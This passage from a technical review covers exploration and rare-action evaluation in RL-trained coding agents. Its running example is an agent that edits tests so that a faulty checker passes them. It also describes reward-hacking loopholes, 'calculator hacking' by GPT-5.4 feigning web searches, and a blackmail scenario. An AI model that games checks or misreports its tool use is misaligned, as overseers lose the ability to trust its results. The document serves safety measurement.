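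Total entropy doesn't show which alternatives remain. If the coding agent lost both of its alternatives and gained 11 useless ones, each with a probability of 0.001, its entropy would rise from 0.064 to 0.087 nats, but its logs would contain no questions.

Peng and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a toy task with three steps, four actions per step and six correct sequences. Plain GRPO converged on one correct sequence. Adding an entropy bonus recovered all six, but accuracy fell to 0.48 because the policy also chose dead ends. Their method, CaSP, kept all six with an accuracy of 1.00.

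CaSP protects the N most likely tokens at each point in a response. When a response succeeds, CaSP divides a share α of each sampled token's credit equally among those N tokens. When a response fails, CaSP increases the penalty only if the sampled token was the most likely one, because penalising a lower-ranked token would mostly raise the probability of the top one. Compared with the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, CaSP raised accuracy on one attempt by 17.6 percentage points and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts by 4.1 points.

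With N = 3 and α = 0.1, rewarding a repair would push the coding agent towards repairing 93.3% of the time and choosing each of the other options 3.3% of the time. Test edits would get the same protection as questions, since CaSP uses rank, not quality. It also applies only where entropy is high relative to the rest of the response, so it might skip a decision the agent already makes almost automatically.

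Anchored Policy Optimization, by Wang and colleagues, takes its list of alternative tokens from the reference model instead. When a response fails, the update lowers the probability of each sampled token and raises the combined probability of the other tokens in the reference model's top eight. When a response succeeds, the policy can sharpen freely, whereas a KL penalty would resist this. Wang and colleagues report single-attempt gains of up to 6% over baselines with a KL penalty. With many attempts, the method recovered 1.5% to 3.3% of the diversity usually lost in training.

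The list prevents probability from going to tokens that the reference model gave low probability. But the push on each listed token is proportional to its current probability, so a token that has nearly vanished recovers slowly. If a failed repair triggered the update, the question would get ten times as much push as the test edit, because it is ten times as likely. The method doesn't help tokens outside the reference model's top eight, even if they are good choices.

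### Steering entropy, or going back

Petrenko and colleagues argue that developers should control entropy throughout training. Their method REPO adjusts the advantages, and ADAPO adjusts the upper and lower clipping limits separately. Both use feedback to hold entropy near a target. In their experiments, models trained this way were more accurate and learned better when training continued on a new task.

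If every ratio stays within the clipping limits, a batch can provably reduce entropy by at most the lower limit and increase it by at most the upper one. With a lower limit of 20%, entropy can still halve in about three batches, so clipping alone doesn't prevent a collapse.

In *Long-MDR*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train web-research agents that can make 75 tool calls in a single task, where one early choice can determine the rest of the search. Entropy normally falls as an agent becomes more confident, so they intervene only if it keeps falling while the reward has stopped improving. They then restore the last checkpoint from before the collapse and resume training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. They don't use the stronger bonus from the start because the agent already explores enough early on, and more pressure to explore could stop it from exploiting what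 works.

Going back to an old checkpoint has a clear advantage for rare actions, because they still have their earlier probabilities there. Raising an action's probability back up from 1% through training can take more than a hundred updates. However, the evidence comes from a single rescue that changed both the bonus and the learning rate, so it doesn't show which change helped.

### Does higher entropy mean better performance?

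Petrenko and colleagues found that runs with more entropy over their whole course tended to reach higher test accuracy. A difference in entropy in only the last few steps hardly mattered. This is the best evidence here for treating entropy as a target, but the runs used different algorithms, which could have affected both entropy and accuracy.

Other results on entropy and performance are mixed. In Jin and colleagues' experiments with training on mathematics, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy was −0.89 on a coding benchmark, +0.63 on instruction following and close to zero on several mathematics benchmarks. Across 15 combinations of clipping limits, Park and colleagues found that entropy was strongly associated with the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts, but had no clear relationship with accuracy on a single attempt.

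*Not All Entropy Is Equal* compares six training methods on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The ranking by entropy didn't match the ranking by accuracy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early on, yet its models answered 61.0% and 71.0% of MATH500 questions correctly, against 63.8% and 71.8% for GRPO.

GTPO did worse on other measures. With 64 attempts per question, its models solved 85.6% and 89.6% of the questions, the lowest figures reported at either model size, while GRPO's solved 93.0% at both sizes. GTPO's models also kept the least variety among correct solution methods.

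Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy on the smaller model but failed badly on the larger one. At step 3,600, the larger model still answered 60.8% of MATH500 questions correctly. Its accuracy was down to 0.2% only 400 steps later, and it never recovered. (The paper's main table gives 72.8% for the step-3,600 checkpoint.) Responses had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share containing a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once nearly every response failed, there were no differences in reward within groups for the model to learn from, and Clip-Cov rarely had any tokens to act on.

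Each method had one run per model size, so some of the rankings could be luck. But one accurate run is enough to show that a model can perform well with almost no entropy. On current evidence, entropy is more useful as a warning that a policy may be losing alternatives than as a quantity to maximise.

### How often must the agent try an alternative?

These studies mostly measure how well the policy performs, not how accurately its alternatives can be evaluated. Estimating an action's success rate to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 96 examples of that action in the worst case, or about 35 if the true rate is 0.9. Collecting 96 examples requires a logging probability of about 10% with 1,000 logs, 1% with 10,000, and 0.01% with a million.

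These figures apply only if one average is enough. If the company wanted separate estimates for 50 equally common kinds of task, the agent would have to ask on 48% of tasks for 10,000 logs to be enough. Old logs may also be misleading if the agent has since become better at using replies.

An alternative can be common enough to evaluate but too rare for efficient group-based training. An evaluator can pool questions from thousands of tasks, but GRPO compares responses to a single prompt. For half of all groups of eight responses to contain a question, the agent must ask one in about 8% of its responses.

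### What deliberate exploration costs

A developer can guarantee enough examples by making the agent take an alternative action in a randomly selected share of runs and recording the probability. Randomising between whole behaviours, for example by instructing the agent to ask a question in 1% of runs, makes more sense than randomising single tokens. If each token had a 0.1% chance of being replaced by one drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, 63% of 1,000-token responses would contain at least one replacement, usually nonsense. Even with whole behaviours, questions asked on instruction may come at worse moments than questions the agent would choose to ask.

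The expected cost of exploring an action is the number of examples multiplied by the loss from each. Spreading the examples over more runs lowers the cost per run but leaves the total the same. For 96 examples, compared with repairing:

| Action | Loss per example, in successful tasks | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | −0.2 | −19 |
| Edit the test | 0.7 | 67 |
| Delete a customer's database (assumed loss) | 1,000 | 96,000 |

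Trying out questions turns out to be worthwhile, although the company can't know that beforehand. Trying out deletions on real customers would be absurd, and the company can reject them without a precise estimate. An entropy bonus can't distinguish between the two because it depends only on the actions' probabilities.

Exploration can also speed up reward hacking if its results go into training while the reward is wrong. With 256 responses per step, raising test edits from 0.1% to 1% of runs would increase their rewards from about 0.26 to 2.6 per step, which is above the 1.92 that every loophole needed to take off in Lyu and colleagues' main experiments. The company could use deliberate test edits to find the checker's mistake, but it should keep those runs out of training until it fixes the checker.

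## Testing rare actions directly

The company can also study questions and test edits in separate runs that it keeps out of training. It needs to know how often the agent takes each action and how well things turn out when it does. Making the agent take an action helps the company measure the results, but not how often the agent would take that action on its own.

### How rare is the action?

A language model gives the exact probability of any particular string, but an action such as editing a test can be written as countless strings. The agent could delete an assertion, change the expected value or skip the whole file, and it could write each of these edits in many ways. The probability of one version is therefore a lower bound on the total. Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed sentence in most of their misuse experiments because they could compute it with a single pass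 through the model. They acknowledge that this doesn't count outputs that give the same information in different words.

The simplest alternative is to run the agent many times and count. If n independent runs contain no test edits, the largest probability p that the result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At a million uses a day, that would be up to 300 test edits a day. Lowering this upper bound to one a day would take about three million clean runs, and the bound would hold only if the test tasks resembled real ones.

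Measuring a rate takes more runs than bounding it. With n runs and a true rate of p, the relative standard error is about 1/√(np), so measuring a rate of 0.001 to within 10% takes about 100,000 runs. A person or program also has to recognise the action. If an automated grader wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand and the action's true rate is one in a million, about 999 of every 1,000 flags will be false.

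### Probabilities too small to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating much smaller probabilities. They drew random inputs from eight specified distributions, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code, and fed them to three small language models with one, two and four layers. The methods had to estimate how often a given token would be the model's top choice for the next position. Wu and Hilton ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs to find the true rates and picked tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was then limited to 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

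Two methods use importance sampling over inputs. They search for inputs that make the target token more likely, sample those more often, and correct for the oversampling with importance weights. One method adjusts each input token separately. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find any input that produces the target token. The better of its two versions records the model's internal activations just before the output and splits each one into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns n samples into n² artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.

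Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. Adjusting tokens separately worked better on the smaller models, while the random walk worked better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because a search for inputs that produce the rare output can fail completely. For example, if a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the outputs as random would give the right probability.

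The follow-up by Parulekar and Liu (2026), *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, uses the same models and the same range of probabilities. Their method also works on activations, but reaches the rare event in stages. It starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats with a stricter threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each stage. If each stage kept a tenth, nine stages would reach a probability of one in a billion.

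They also criticise how Wu and Hilton compared methods. The original score for an estimate q of a true probability p was

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

This score is infinite when the estimate q is zero, and the input searches often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore applied a fitted correction to each method's estimates before scoring them. Fitting the correction requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable penalty for estimates that are too low.

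The ranking of the methods depends on that penalty. The original score gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high. Under this kind of penalty, the older extrapolation method beats the staged one because it tends to overestimate. When the penalties for the two kinds of error are about equal, the staged method wins on the one-layer and four-layer models and ties on the two-layer model. Someone checking for a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

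Some activations in the staged method may not correspond to any possible text. The true rates at the bottom of the range are also uncertain, because 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four successes at those rates.

Both studies measure how often random inputs lead to a rare output when the model always picks its top token. The coding agent's situation is instead fixed, and the rarity comes from randomly sampling its response. If this agent always picked its top option, it would repair every time.

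### One prompt, many possible responses

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied that case by sending 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always picked its top token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

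To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, they build a copy of the model that misbehaves more often. They compute the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless examples, and add a multiple of it to the copy's activations as it writes. They then apply ordinary importance weights to the copy's harmful responses. These weights are mostly small because the copy misbehaves often.

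Suppose a steered copy of the coding agent edits the test in half of its runs, and every such run is 500 times as likely under the copy as under the original. Measuring the original's rate of 0.001 to within 10% would then take 100 runs of the copy instead of 100,000 runs of the original. In practice the reduction is smaller because the ratios vary between responses. Angell and colleagues matched their brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. To limit how much the ratios vary over long responses, they can use the copy for only the first few tokens and then switch back to the original model, which makes the ratio for every later token exactly 1.

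The copy must also misbehave in the same ways as the original. If it only deletes assertions, while the original usually skips whole test files, most estimates will be too low. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how well such copies reproduce a model's own rare behaviour. They sampled 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from a small Qwen model and chose 21 cases, such as swearing in reply to a particular prompt, with probabilities from 0.00001 to 0.1. No method produced faithful samples with little compute. Special prompts and steering needed little compute, but their samples stayed far from the real ones even with more. Fine-tuning on genuine examples matched these methods after about a million model calls and kept improving, but it requires finding those examples by ordinary sampling first.

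A rate measured on one prompt may not hold for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful rephrasing.

### Forecasting a whole deployment

Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst prompt will be in a set much larger than a developer can test. They estimate the probability p of the behaviour on each test prompt and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). The highest score tends to rise by a constant amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, so they fit a straight line to the ten highest test scores and extend it to the larger set.

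For example, suppose that the riskiest 1% of tasks make the coding agent edit tests with probability at least 0.001, and the riskiest 0.1% with probability at least 0.01. If p is this threshold probability, −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, which is two thirds of its earlier value. If the pattern continues, the threshold will be about 0.05 for the riskiest 0.01% and 0.13 for the riskiest 0.001%. By evaluating 1,000 tasks, developers could therefore predict that the next 100,000 will include one on which the agent edits tests about once in eight attempts.

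In tests on dangerous chemical and biological information, these forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true worst case 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The forecasts rely on future prompts coming from the same distribution as the test prompts. The tests extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, because checking a larger forecast would have taken too much compute.

OpenAI uses past conversations to make its test prompts realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) keep the beginning of a real conversation and have an unreleased model write the next response. Across three GPT-5-series releases, the predicted rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay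 the same as for the previous model, but it was more accurate for behaviours whose rates changed by at least half.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. The method is also limited by sample size, since a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

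Outsiders often have neither past conversations nor access to a model's internals. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) need only the model's responses. They use a second, open model to turn random numbers into prompts, then narrow down in stages to the prompts that produce the most extreme responses. They estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write excessively long answers, in some cases with as few as 200 queries. They warn that the results are for comparing models and don't predict rates in real use, because the prompts come from an artificial distribution.

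### Forcing the action

To find out how good a rare action is, a developer can restore a situation, insert the action, let the policy continue, and score the result. The cost of these forced rollouts doesn't depend on how rare the action is. For a success rate q and a 95% margin of d, the number of runs is

n = 1.96² q(1 − q)/d²

Comparing two actions means replacing q(1 − q) with the sum for both. For asking (0.9) and repairing (0.7), that sum is 0.30.

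| Margin on the difference | Forced runs of each action | Ordinary runs that would contain as many questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 115 | 11,500 |
| 0.05 | 460 | 46,000 |
| 0.02 | 2,900 | 290,000 |

The real difference is 0.2, so 115 runs of each action would usually be enough to show that asking is better. The runs should cover many tasks, because repeating one task would show only whether asking helps with that task.

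Exposing a mistaken reward can take even less testing. If the company forces the policy to make 20 test edits and the checker passes all of them, it almost certainly accepts more than 86% of such edits. People can see that the edits are worthless, so they can spot the mistake long before training makes the action common.

Costs rise quickly when a developer doesn't know which choice matters. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) went through GPT-3.5's responses token by token, trying up to ten likely tokens at each position and sampling 30 continuations of each. Analysing one response took about a million tokens and cost about $2. On a question about an actress, the likely answers stayed stable until the model named a particular person in its first reasoning step, after which it almost always gave the same wrong answer. The share of responses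 with at least one such turning point ranged from 0% on a coin-flipping task to 63% on a task about joining the last letters of names.

They tested only tokens with a probability of at least 5%, which would exclude both of the coding agent's alternatives if they were single tokens. With 30 continuations, the margin of error can also be as large as 0.18. The method takes a lot of compute, but limiting it to positions where the model is uncertain can mislead. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) shows that a model may be uncertain between "company" and "company's" when the choice makes no difference to the answer. That study also substitutes tokens and runs several continuations to see which substitutions matter.

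### A forced action isn't quite the agent's own

The wording of a forced action can affect what follows. *Thought Branches* (2025) inserted sentences into a model's reasoning in a scenario where the model could commit blackmail. The effects were small and inconsistent when the sentences were written by hand, or taken from another model or from the same model in a different context. Sentences the model produced at that point changed its behaviour substantially. Forcing a model to ask a handwritten question might therefore make asking look less useful than it is.

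The company could instead sample the agent's next step until it asks a question by itself, then continue from there. This takes about 100 attempts per question and 1,000 per test edit, but each attempt can stop as soon as the agent chooses something else. This method favours tasks where the agent is already inclined to ask. Forcing a question on every task gives more weight to the other tasks, so the result may be lower if the agent normally asks only when the instructions are unclear.

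Even with natural wording, a forced rollout measures the action's value under the current policy, which has little practice using replies. If the agent failed to use half of the replies that could have led to success, asking would score 0.45 instead of 0.9, and the company would wrongly conclude that repairing was better. In Zhou and Li's arithmetic experiment, the trained model could still complete openings it had stopped choosing, but a model may not manage this with an action it never learned to follow up. To check, the company could train the agent on what to do after asking a question, without rewarding the question itself, and then measure again.

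### When the situation can't be restored

Restoring a text is easy because the model needs only the earlier tokens. An agent's situation also includes files, databases and other services, which may have changed since the original run. Williams and colleagues say that rebuilding everything exactly may be impossible, but that letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

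They have another language model simulate the tools, and they tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that moment, past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. A second model, used to tell real sessions from simulated ones, mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked this information.

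This is encouraging for ordinary actions, but Williams and colleagues note that the original session helps less when the new model takes a very different path. A rare action often puts the model on such a path. If the model asks a question that nobody asked in the original session, the simulator has no reply to copy.

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simpler approach at the bank Nubank. During testing, its customer-service agent receives made-up responses from any tool that would change something, while tools that only look up information can stay live. A hundred test conversations take less than ten minutes, but they don't show how the agent's actions would have affected the bank's systems.

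People are harder to reset than tools, because a user who has already answered a question can't answer it again as if for the first time. A simulated user can be reset, but the estimated value of asking then depends on how realistic the simulated replies are.

### Asking people about actions nobody took

Evaluators can also show an expert a logged situation and ask what would have happened after a different action. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) gives a way to combine these annotations with the logs.

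Adding each annotation as a new log can distort the result. Suppose two tasks are equally common, and every action earns 1 on the first and 0 on the second, so any policy's value is 0.5. The data contain one log of each task. If an expert annotates another action only for the first task, and the developer adds the annotation as a third log, the first task makes up two thirds of the data and the estimated value becomes 2/3.

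Tang and Wiens avoid this by giving each log a total weight of 1, divided between the logged action and any annotated ones. For one log with action a and reward r, the estimate is

w_a [π(a|s)/μ⁺(a|s)] r + Σ_b w_b [π(b|s)/μ⁺(b|s)] g_b

Here g_b is the expert's score for action b, and the weights w add up to 1. The denominator μ⁺(a|s) replaces the logging probability and is the average weight that action a receives in situation s, whether from logs or annotations. The final estimate averages this expression over all logs.

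Suppose the company wants to evaluate a policy that always asks. For every log without a question, an expert estimates how well a question would have gone, and that annotation gets half the log's weight. μ⁺ for asking is then 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.505, so the importance weight falls from 100 to about 2. If the annotations are accurate, the estimate is unbiased even when the logs contain no questions. If an action has neither logs nor annotations, the estimator counts its reward as zero, as ordinary importance weighting does.

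Tang and Wiens also prove that the experts' errors bias the estimate by the average annotation error for each action, multiplied by the share of that action's weight that comes from annotations. In this example the share is 0.495/0.505, or 98%. If experts overrate questions by 0.1, the estimate will be about 0.098 too high. Collecting more annotations from the same experts will average out their random disagreements, but it won't correct a misconception they share.

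The task is harder when an action has later consequences, because the expert must estimate the total future reward if the target policy makes all the later choices. For a clarifying question, that means guessing what the user would reply and what the agent would do with the reply. The estimates depend on the target policy, so in principle each new policy needs new annotations. Tang and Wiens's estimators did better than purely offline ones on simple bandit problems and in a simulator modelled on healthcare, even when the annotations were imperfect. Those simulations don't show how accurately real experts would predict outcomes. The company could test this by comparing its experts' predictions with the results of a few dozen forced rollouts.

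Annotation is most useful for actions that nobody should try even once, such as deleting a customer's database.
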